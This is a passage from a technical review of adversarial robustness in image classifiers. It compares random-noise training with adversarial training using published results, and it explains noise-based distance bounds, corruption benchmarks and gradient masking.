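$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

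It equals 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and $D$ if they vary equally in all $D$ directions. The other method estimates dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower limit for sets of very high dimension.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, and about 10 for real pictures of a single class. The nearest-neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real pictures. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network accepts exponentially more pictures as cats than people would, which they call exponential misalignment.

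The gap was similar in larger networks. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real pictures. For CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, the ratio was above 135,000 for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters. The samples for both kinds of prompt looked like noise.

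Salvatore and colleagues explain the link to vulnerability with a simplified model in which the set is a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions. Its average squared distance from a random point is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Each missing dimension adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In simulations with $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension. That is still an ordinary distance of about 7, whereas an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. High dimension alone therefore doesn't bring the set close enough in this model.

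Salvatore and colleagues' main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds that were lower in dimension and further from random noise. Even in the most robust networks, the manifolds' dimension, measured by participation ratio, was about 250, far above that of real pictures. Most samples from the manifolds looked like noise, but a few from a network with 71% robust accuracy were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These came from the classes with the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140. The researchers found the same overall trend on ImageNet.

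The correlation may partly come from how dimension was measured. The samples start as random noise, which varies equally in every direction. If a network is easy to fool, a small change is enough to make it confidently classify noise as a cat, so the samples keep almost all of the noise's original variation. A high participation ratio may therefore be a sign of vulnerability rather than a separate cause. The 90% threshold also requires larger changes to the noise for robust networks, which typically give even correctly classified test pictures a probability of only 60% to 70%.

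Moderate robustness doesn't require a low dimension either. One of the networks had 43% robust accuracy, yet its participation ratio was 3,016 for frogs and at least 1,397 for every other class.

Salvatore and colleagues' account seems compatible with the features view, although they present it as a rival. They argue that if non-robust features were the only cause, robust networks would just stop using those features, and the whole set of pictures they accept as members of a class wouldn't shrink. But a network that relies on a faint texture to recognise cats will accept any picture with that texture, so its set of "cats" will be enormous. If adversarial training makes the network require ears and fur as well, the set will shrink.

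Exponential misalignment is therefore better understood as a geometric description of the inputs that a vulnerable network assigns to a class. It doesn't explain how training produces such a network, or why a new network can learn the correct classes from another network's adversarial examples.

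## Why is random noise so much weaker than an attack?

Random noise rarely fools a network, even when a deliberate change of the same size fools it every time, as in Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST tests. Most of this gap arises because the network has many inputs, so it appears whether the underlying weakness is a memorised label, a non-robust feature or something else.

Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 picture, each with a weight of 1. An attacker who can change each input by one unit can raise the score by 3,072 by increasing them all. If each input instead goes up or down by one unit at random, most of the changes cancel. The average shift is zero and the typical shift is √3072, or about 55, because the variances of independent changes add up. The attack is therefore about 55 times as strong as noise that changes every input by the same amount. The chance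 that the noise raises the score by even a tenth as much as the attack is less than 1 in 50 million.

With unequal weights $w_i$ and a change of $\varepsilon$ per input, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\text{shift from chosen signs}}{\text{typical shift from random signs}} = \frac{\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|}{\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}} = \frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}.$$

This ratio is $\sqrt n$ for $n$ equal weights, about $0.8\sqrt n$ for randomly chosen weights (44 for CIFAR-10), and 1 if the classifier uses only one input. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved that the same ratio applies to noise drawn uniformly from within an ℓ∞ budget.

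The gap widens as pictures get larger. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that an attack's effect would grow in proportion to $n$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this to $\sqrt n$, because the usual starting weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ to keep a unit's output at the same scale. With such weights, noise of a fixed size per pixel has the same typical effect at every resolution, while the attack's effect grows. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to up to 256 by 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information. After ordinary training, the networks' sensitivity to attack still grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt n$, although their clean accuracy did not change. Strong adversarial training removed most of this growth.

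### Random directions and nearly flat boundaries

The same factor applies to ℓ2 distance. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the shortest route to the boundary, so a random step of length 1 moves only about $1/\sqrt n$ along that route. Random noise must therefore be roughly $\sqrt n$ times as large as an attack to cross a flat boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) established this difference for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended it to networks whose boundaries bend only slightly near the picture.

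Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only within $m$ randomly chosen dimensions out of $n$. The shortest successful change is then about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as in an unrestricted attack. With 1% of the dimensions, it is only ten times as long, which may still be hard to see, so even a limited search restores much of the attacker's advantage over random noise. The researchers tested this prediction on four networks, including VGG-19 on ImageNet, with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions. The measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones.

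Their guarantee is much looser for a single random direction. At the setting they plot, it allows anything from about 0.3 to 33 times $\sqrt n$, partly because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. The experiments of Franceschi and colleagues are more informative. Their formula closely predicted how much uniform random noise VGG-19 could withstand on 200 ImageNet pictures. It also correctly predicted that most pictures would keep their label after being reduced to three-bit colour, which distorts them far more visibly than an attack does.

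Noise often fails to fool a network even when it is much larger than the attack. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to distinguish pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and also tested two standard ImageNet networks. For each picture that an attack could fool, they drew 2,000 random perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the attack. The noise columns show the share of those pictures that the network misclassified at least once.

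| Test pictures | Attack succeeds | Noise, up to 2 times | Noise, up to 5 times | Noise, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic-sign pairs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues proved that if a flat boundary lies at distance $d$, a random point within a distance $r$ of the picture falls on the wrong side with a probability of at most

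$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For CIFAR-10 and $r = 10d$, this probability is about 1 in 10 million, so 2,000 tries should cause an error on at most 2 pictures in 10,000, but they did so on 40.6%. One possible reason is that the attack did not find the nearest error. If the true distance were half as long, each try would cause an error about 0.3% of the time, and almost every picture would be misclassified at least once. Another possible reason is that the boundary curves around the picture. Either way, counting mistakes on a few noisy copies is a poor test for adversarial examples.

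These comparisons fix the total length of the noise. If the noise instead has a fixed size per pixel, its length grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. This exactly offsets the shrinking fraction of it that points toward a flat boundary, so its chance of crossing that boundary does not vanish in high dimensions. A network's error rate in noise can therefore be used to estimate the distance to its nearest error.

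### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose that a network classifies a picture $x_0$ correctly and that the nearest boundary is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance $d$. Everything beyond it is an error, so the errors fill a half-space. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the number of pixels. The noisy copy is an error if this number exceeds $d$. Write $\mu$ for the share of noisy copies that are errors, and $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian number (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is below $t$. Then

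$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative when $\mu$ is below one half, so the minus sign makes the distance positive.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1% in noise. The nearest error is then 0.23 away, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54, away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. A low error rate in noise is therefore not reassuring for these pictures. It would be reassuring with only three input values, because a typical noisy copy would lie 0.17 away, closer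 than the nearest error.

Reducing the error rate moves the boundary away very slowly. For $\sigma = 0.1$, the formula gives these distances:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

At a given error rate, heavier noise implies a larger distance to the nearest error, but a robust network would still have to make almost no errors in that noise. On ImageNet, changes with an ℓ2 length of 5 can be almost invisible. Ford and colleagues calculate that resisting them would require an error rate below $10^{-15}$ even in noise with $\sigma = 0.6$.

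### How well the formula fits real networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They plotted the medians for groups of 50 pictures. Most medians lay close to the line for a flat boundary, both for ordinary networks and for those trained with noise. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from this line, and its errors were further away than the formula predicted.

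The fit has limits, because medians hide differences between pictures, PGD may miss closer errors, and the search stopped at a distance of 1. For two individual pictures, the formula was only roughly right. On one from ImageNet, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at $\sigma = 0.08$. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same picture found an error of another class at 0.024. On the other picture, from CIFAR-10, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog" at $\sigma = 0.04$, and the attack found an error at 0.159. Ford and colleagues give the prediction as 0.081, but the formula gives about 0.11 for that error rate.

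They also drew two-dimensional slices of the space around pictures. In some slices, the error found with PGD and an error found with noise were in the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge. Other slices were more complicated.

MNIST is a clear exception. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resists small ℓ∞ changes, apparently by rounding pixel values towards black or white, which makes its response far from linear. Its accuracy in Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. A network that learns to undo one particular kind of change can therefore be more resistant to attack than an ordinary network but less accurate in noise.

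### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

A result about Gaussian distributions avoids the assumption of a flat boundary, but it concerns a different distance. Let $E$ be any set of errors, of any shape, and let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies of $x_0$ that fall in it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for every distance $r \ge 0$,

$$P(\text{a noisy copy lies within } r \text{ of } E) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

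If $\mu$ is below one half, the right-hand side reaches one half when $r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error.

A circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area, and a half-space plays the corresponding role for Gaussian noise. Among all sets that contain a given share of the noisy copies, a half-space gains the fewest additional copies when its edge moves outwards by a fixed distance. The inequality is therefore exact when the errors form a half-space. If they form any other set covering the same share of noisy copies, the typical noisy copy is at least as close to an error.

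With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy pictures are within 0.23 of an error for every possible classifier, but the clean picture can be much farther from one. Suppose the errors are all the points more than 5.71 away from a clean CIFAR-10 picture. Its noisy copies lie about 5.54 from it, give or take 0.07, so about 1% of them are errors. The typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, while the clean picture is 5.71 away. That is about 25 times the distance the half-space formula gives for the same error rate.

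So the inequality proves that a classifier can be robust on noisy pictures only if its error rate in noise is very low. Extending that conclusion to clean pictures requires evidence about the shape of the boundary, and Ford and colleagues' comparisons provide only some of that evidence.

Ford and colleagues also measured how close five networks came to the limit by running 200 steps of PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture. The median distances were near the maximum that the networks' error rates allowed. PGD can overestimate these distances, so the networks may be further below the limit than they appear. They conclude that adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network more robust on noisy pictures mainly by reducing its error rate in noise.

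### Comparing the two training objectives

A Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near a picture by its slope and curvature, shows how much it matters that noise augmentation averages the loss while adversarial training takes its maximum. Write $g_i$ for the slope of the loss in pixel value $i$ and $h_{ij}$ for its second derivatives. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \frac12\sum_{i,j} h_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j .$$

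Under Gaussian noise, each $\delta_i$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the slope terms average to zero. The terms that mix different pixels also average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\delta)\big] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i h_{ii} .$$

The added penalty is $n\sigma^2/2$ times the average curvature. An attacker chooses the signs of the changes, so the slope terms add up instead of cancelling:

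$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_* .$$

The dual norm $\|g\|_*$ is the largest effect a change of size 1 can have. For an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of the absolute slopes, and for an ℓ2 budget it is the length of the gradient. If the loss around a picture is steep but straight, a small attack raises the loss a lot, while noise adds no penalty. The average curvature can even be negative, and then noise lowers the loss. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues called such noise "very inefficient" at preventing adversarial examples.

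Noise does penalise steepness once training has fitted the targets on average. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, proved this for squared loss. Take a network with one output $y(x)$ and a target $t$. Expanding the loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(y(x+\delta)-t\big)^2\Big] \approx \tfrac12(y-t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[\|\nabla y\|_2^2 + (y-t)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}\Big].$$

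At the minimum, a sufficiently flexible network's output is close to the average target for each input, so the term with $y - t$ averages to zero at this order of approximation. This leaves a penalty on the squared length of the output's gradient. Bishop obtained a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, with each squared slope divided by $y(1-y)$. Both results require noise small enough for the expansion to hold, and the derivation assumes a large dataset.

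In a linear model that fits its target exactly ($y = t$), random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to each input add $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$ to the average squared loss, while the worst ℓ∞ change of the same size adds $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2$. With 3,072 equal weights, the attack's penalty, or added loss, is 3,072 times as large, so noise would need to be 55 times as strong to match it. For an attack budget of 8/255, that means a standard deviation of about 1.74 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would obscure the picture.

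Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the slope approximation for attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. They trained some networks with a direct penalty on the loss gradient and others on one-step or PGD attacks. With the penalties suitably scaled, all of these methods gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability, and a network's average gradient closely predicted its vulnerability. But the test attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.5% of its range. Curvature may matter more at 8/255, which is about six times as large.

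### What noise training can be expected to do

Both calculations suggest that noise training should help somewhat. Correcting errors on noisy copies pushes a nearly flat boundary away from the picture, and the gradient penalty makes the output less steep. But the protection should extend only a few multiples of $\sigma$ from the picture, not the full length of the noise.

This may explain why noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ worked so well on Kindermans and Staats's squiggles, where the ℓ2 budget was 0.15. With a flat boundary, an error rate in noise of about 3% would be low enough to keep the nearest error outside that budget. But resisting a CIFAR-10 attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would require fewer than 3 errors in 10 million noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.1$. An ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can be as damaging as an ℓ2 attack of 1.74 if all the slopes are equally large, and the required error rate would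 then be below $10^{-67}$.

Training includes far too few noisy copies of each picture to reveal such rare errors. Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 passes with fresh noise, so the networks saw 200 noisy copies of each picture. If a network got 1 in 1,000 copies of a picture wrong throughout training, the chance that it saw any of those copies would be only 18%. Yet at $\sigma = 0.1$, the half-space formula would place an error just 0.31 away from the picture. Stronger noise makes errors more common in training but also hides the picture's content, and networks trained on heavy noise still misclassify many new noisy pictures.

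Adversarial training avoids this sampling problem by searching for the errors. Goodfellow and colleagues compare it to picking the hardest examples from all the noisy inputs. The largest loss within a budget is never smaller than the average loss over noise confined to that budget, so making the largest loss small makes the average small too. The reverse does not hold, because the average can be low even when the loss is very high in one rare direction. PGD can follow the gradient towards that direction in a few steps. Suppose instead that a random search on a CIFAR-10 picture can use perturbations up to five times as long as the shortest successful attack. If the boundary is flat, the bound of Sutton and colleagues implies that the search would need more than $10^{27}$ tries on average to find one error.

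## How much does training on noisy images help against attacks?

Random noise rarely causes the errors that an attacker searches for, so noise augmentation should give some protection, but less than adversarial training. Ford and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 when they ran 100 steps of PGD against an ordinary network, a network trained on noisy images and the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had published. The adversarially trained network resisted the attacks best. Ford and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and describe the improvement from noise as moderate.

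In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet pictures and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half the pictures. The noise had a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

They also trained a network against noise that a second, smaller network had learned to make as harmful as possible. This generator turns random numbers into noise, treating each pixel separately and without looking at the picture. With $\phi$ for the generator's weights and $p_\phi$ for the distribution of its noise, the objective is

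$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big], \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \varepsilon .$$

This approach falls between noise augmentation, which uses a fixed noise distribution, and adversarial training, where the attacker picks a separate change for each image. The table shows accuracy under white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights.

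| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.12 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by about 10 percentage points without reducing clean accuracy. But the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, and the noise-trained network still lost 47 of its 75 points, while the adversarially trained network lost two. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 is about 16 times as large, so the noise-trained network would probably classify almost no images correctly at that limit.

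Training with learned noise made the network much more resistant to noise than training with Gaussian noise did, but hardly more resistant to attacks. Rusak and colleagues measured how long a random Gaussian perturbation had to be before the network made a mistake. The median ℓ2 length was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 after training with Gaussian noise and 137 after training with learned noise. Robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was only half a percentage point higher with learned noise than with Gaussian noise.

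On MNIST, how much training with noise helps depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019), Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues trained networks on noisy digits and attacked them with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. In the white-box test, they ran 40 steps of PGD with each of two losses, and the table gives the lower accuracy. In the transfer test, they made the adversarial examples on an ordinary network.

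| Training | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 99.4% | 1.1% | 80.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 11.8% | 89.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.7 | 99.1% | 13.7% | 89.1% |
| Noise, σ = 1.0 | 98.2% | 1.9% | 83.1% |
| Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.2% | 96.8% |

The noise-trained networks still had plenty of adversarial examples, but they were mostly different from the ones that fool an ordinary network. The last column on its own might therefore give the false impression that noise is nearly as good as adversarial training.

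### Noisy test pictures are harder than noisy training pictures

Training with noise gives limited protection partly because networks don't classify noisy images reliably, even after extensive training on them. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels and tested each network at the level it was trained on.

| Noise level σ | Accuracy on noisy training pictures | Accuracy on noisy test pictures |
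|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

At $\sigma = 0.15$ the gap is more than 22 points, compared with about 5 for an ordinary network on clean pictures. The training program draws fresh noise every time, so the network can't have memorised particular noisy copies. It had apparently learned the training pictures well enough to recognise them through the noise. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in adversarial training.

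The gap was smaller on ImageNet. An Inception v3 network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.4$ reached 78.3% accuracy on noisy training images and 65.2% on noisy test images. Its accuracy on clean test images fell only from 75.9% to 74.2%. However, it still made far too many errors on noisy images for its decision boundaries to be a safe distance from the clean images.

The errors were also spread over many pictures. Ford and colleagues trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$. For about 40% of the test pictures, it misclassified at least 1 in 1,000 noisy copies. If the decision boundaries are roughly flat, an attacker could fool the network on those pictures with changes of at most 0.31 in ℓ2 norm.

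### Corruptions are a different problem

Noise training helps more with corruption robustness, which is accuracy on pictures degraded by chance. The usual test on ImageNet is ImageNet-C, a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and file compression, each at five levels of severity. Ford and colleagues applied 11 of these to pictures in the computer's memory, leaving out Gaussian noise because the network had trained on it. Noise training raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%.

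Most of that gain came from two corruptions that are kinds of noise. Accuracy rose from 38.7% to 67.5% on shot noise, which imitates a camera in poor light, and from 38.0% to 66.4% on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels. Average accuracy on the other nine corruptions rose only from 46.4% to 49.4%. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on pictures with reduced contrast.

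Even the gain on noise depended on whether the images were compressed. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network correctly classified 57% of images when Gaussian noise was added in memory, but only 10% of the published versions, which are compressed JPEG files. The two versions are hard to tell apart by eye. Noise training improved the overall average by about 4 points on the compressed files, compared with 7.6 points without compression.

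CIFAR-10 has a similar benchmark, on which Ford and colleagues could include an adversarially trained network. Each figure is an average over the five severity levels. For the noise-trained network, they drew $\sigma$ at random between 0 and 0.1 for each image.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Motion blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 81.2% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
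| Noise | 81.2% | 91.8% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 72.7% | 77.0% |

The averages for noise training and adversarial training are almost equal, yet the two networks differ a lot in how well they resist PGD. Both did much worse than the ordinary network on fog and low contrast. At the most severe level of low contrast, accuracy was 86% for the ordinary network, 55% for the adversarially trained one and 19% for the noise-trained one. Training with stronger noise, with $\sigma$ up to 0.4, lowered the average over all corruptions to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

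Rusak and colleagues got better results from noise by tuning it. On the compressed ImageNet-C files, their network trained with $\sigma = 0.5$ reached 49.4% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Excluding the noise corruptions from the test, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. They partly credited the better result to keeping half of every batch clean and starting from a trained network. They also found that a single well-chosen noise level beat a mixture of levels on the non-noise corruptions. Learned noise raised overall accuracy to 51.1%. It reached 52.6% when they let the noise generator coordinate neighbouring pixels and added training images repainted in the style of various artworks.

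Adversarial training, by contrast, lowered accuracy on this benchmark. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1%, about 10 points below the ordinary one. Much of the gap comes from its lower accuracy on all pictures, since it kept 48% of its clean accuracy on the corrupted pictures and the ordinary network kept 52%. Still, a network can become much harder to attack without getting any better at handling fog or blur. Rusak's learned noise shows that a network can also get better at handling such corruptions while becoming only slightly harder to attack.

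### Gradient masking

A defence can make attacks fail without removing any adversarial examples. PGD uses the gradient to choose how to change the image, so it fails if the defence makes the gradient uninformative. Researchers call this gradient masking.

The simplest case needs no new training. If a network's score for the right class is 5 higher than for the nearest wrong class, the wrong class gets a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises the lead to 500 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about $10^{-217}$, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The loss is then flat, so its gradient is zero and PGD never moves. But multiplying the scores doesn't change which class comes first, so every picture that fooled the original network still fools this one.

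Other defences mask gradients by rounding pixel values, which makes the output constant between steps, or by resizing the picture at random, which changes the gradient's direction each time. A loss surface with many small bumps can also stop PGD before it finds an error.

Researchers look for several warning signs: accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or random restarts, an attacker allowed to change the image without limit sometimes fails, a one-step attack beats a longer one with the same limit on changes, or an attack borrowed from another network beats a direct one. None of these checks is conclusive. The strongest test is an adaptive attack, designed after studying how the particular defence works. Against the example above, the attacker would divide the scores by 100, or raise the difference between the scores instead of the usual loss.

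Ford and colleagues suggest testing defences on images with Gaussian noise as another check. They tried this on six kinds of published ImageNet defence that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, learned denoising and random resizing. None improved accuracy on the noisy images. A defence that had moved the errors further from the clean images should have improved it, at least if the decision boundaries are roughly flat.

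The check can be wrong in both directions. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which resists small ℓ∞ changes, would fail it. When Ford and colleagues turned a fifth of the pixels black, that network's accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary one. A network trained on noise will pass easily, even if it barely resists attacks.

Gradient masking can make a defence look more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that gradient masking had affected the original tests of that defence, published the same year, and that the defence was less robust than claimed. It had done well against AutoAttack, and attacks on it produced changes that made visual sense to people. Researchers had previously seen such changes in robust networks, which suggested that the attacks were working properly and the robustness was real.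 Perturbations for ME-Net, an earlier defence, were also interpretable, but it later showed little robustness to adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10.

### Strong claims for noise

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat proposed Gaussian noise augmentation as a defence in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017). In later PGD tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, training with noise gave only modest protection.

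Training with noise gets some of its better results on images that were attacked in advance. *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the test set of a public competition, whose adversarial CIFAR-10 images were made by attacking a group of other models. A ResNet-18 trained on clean images classified 37.2% of the adversarial images correctly, and one trained on images with mild Gaussian noise classified 64.3% correctly. This is a transfer test, like the last column of the MNIST table. No attacker had adapted the images to the noise-trained network, so the result doesn't indicate how it would do against someone who had its weights.

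The most ambitious claim comes from Shafahi and colleagues, who ask in their subtitle whether two simple techniques could replace adversarial training. Label smoothing changes the training labels so that the network never learns to be certain. Instead of 100% for the right class, the label becomes

$$y_{\text{smooth}} = y - \alpha\Big(y - \frac{1}{k}\Big),$$

where $k$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ sets the amount of smoothing. They used values as high as $\alpha = 0.95$. With ten classes, the right class then gets a probability of only 14.5% and each wrong class gets 9.5%. The other technique, logit squeezing, adds a penalty for large scores.

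A linear approximation explains why these techniques might help, and why they need noise. If $z_y$ is the score of the true class and $z_{\bar y}$ that of a wrong one, the smallest ℓ∞ change that swaps them is about

$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_{\bar y}}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_{\bar y}\|_1}.$$

The top of the fraction is the true class's lead, and the bottom is how fast an attacker can reduce that lead. Adversarial training shrinks both, but it shrinks the bottom much more. Label smoothing alone shrinks the lead so much that the network ends up slightly worse off. Combined with noise, it also makes the bottom far smaller. On MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 0% with smoothing alone, about 12% with noise alone, and 79% for one network trained with both. Adversarial training reached 93%.

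On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report over 73% accuracy under attack for label smoothing with noise, compared with 64% for adversarial training. The attack was seven-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but they had made the adversarial examples on a different network. When they attacked two of the smoothed networks directly with 20-step PGD, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 41.3% for one and from 73.7% to 31.3% for the other, which used less smoothing.

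Their best direct results came from logit squeezing with noise. One network had 90.5% clean accuracy and 49.7% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, ahead of the 45.8% they list for Mądry and colleagues' network. They then attacked it harder:

| Steps of PGD | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 49.7% | 45.3% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 40.9% |

Shafahi and colleagues accept that their network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such attacks. They argue that their network does not mask gradients, because an attack with an unlimited budget reduced its accuracy to zero and the loss looked smooth around several images.

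Other figures in their appendix are more worrying. One heavily smoothed network kept 46.8% accuracy against PGD on the usual loss but only 19.3% against PGD on the difference between scores, so the first attack was missing many errors. A different network kept about 33% against 20 steps of PGD but only 1.1% against a single step with the same budget. Its true robust accuracy was therefore at most 1.1%, unless the measurement was faulty. A fault is possible, because the same network scored only about 10% on every transferred attack, as it would if it gave the same answer to every picture.

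The CIFAR-100 results are similar. As the attack grew from 7 to 200 steps, a logit-squeezed network's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 26.0%, while an adversarially trained network's fell only from 20.1% to 16.5%. The logit-squeezed network remained more accurate, but the other network is a weak baseline because it was trained against only two steps of PGD. Noise combined with these penalties probably gives more protection than noise alone, but how much more is uncertain without an attack designed for this defence.

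### Probabilistic and worst-case robustness

Noise training looks much better if the question is how often a random change causes a mistake. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, separate this from the robustness measured so far. A network's probabilistic robustness on a picture is the share of random perturbations that leave its answer correct:

$$\text{PR}(x) = P_{\delta\sim\text{noise}}\big(\text{the network labels } x+\delta \text{ correctly}\big).$$

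Worst-case robustness requires that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer. It is the right measure when an attacker chooses the perturbation. Probabilistic robustness may be more useful for a camera in bad weather, if the random changes used to measure it resemble those in the conditions the camera will be used in.
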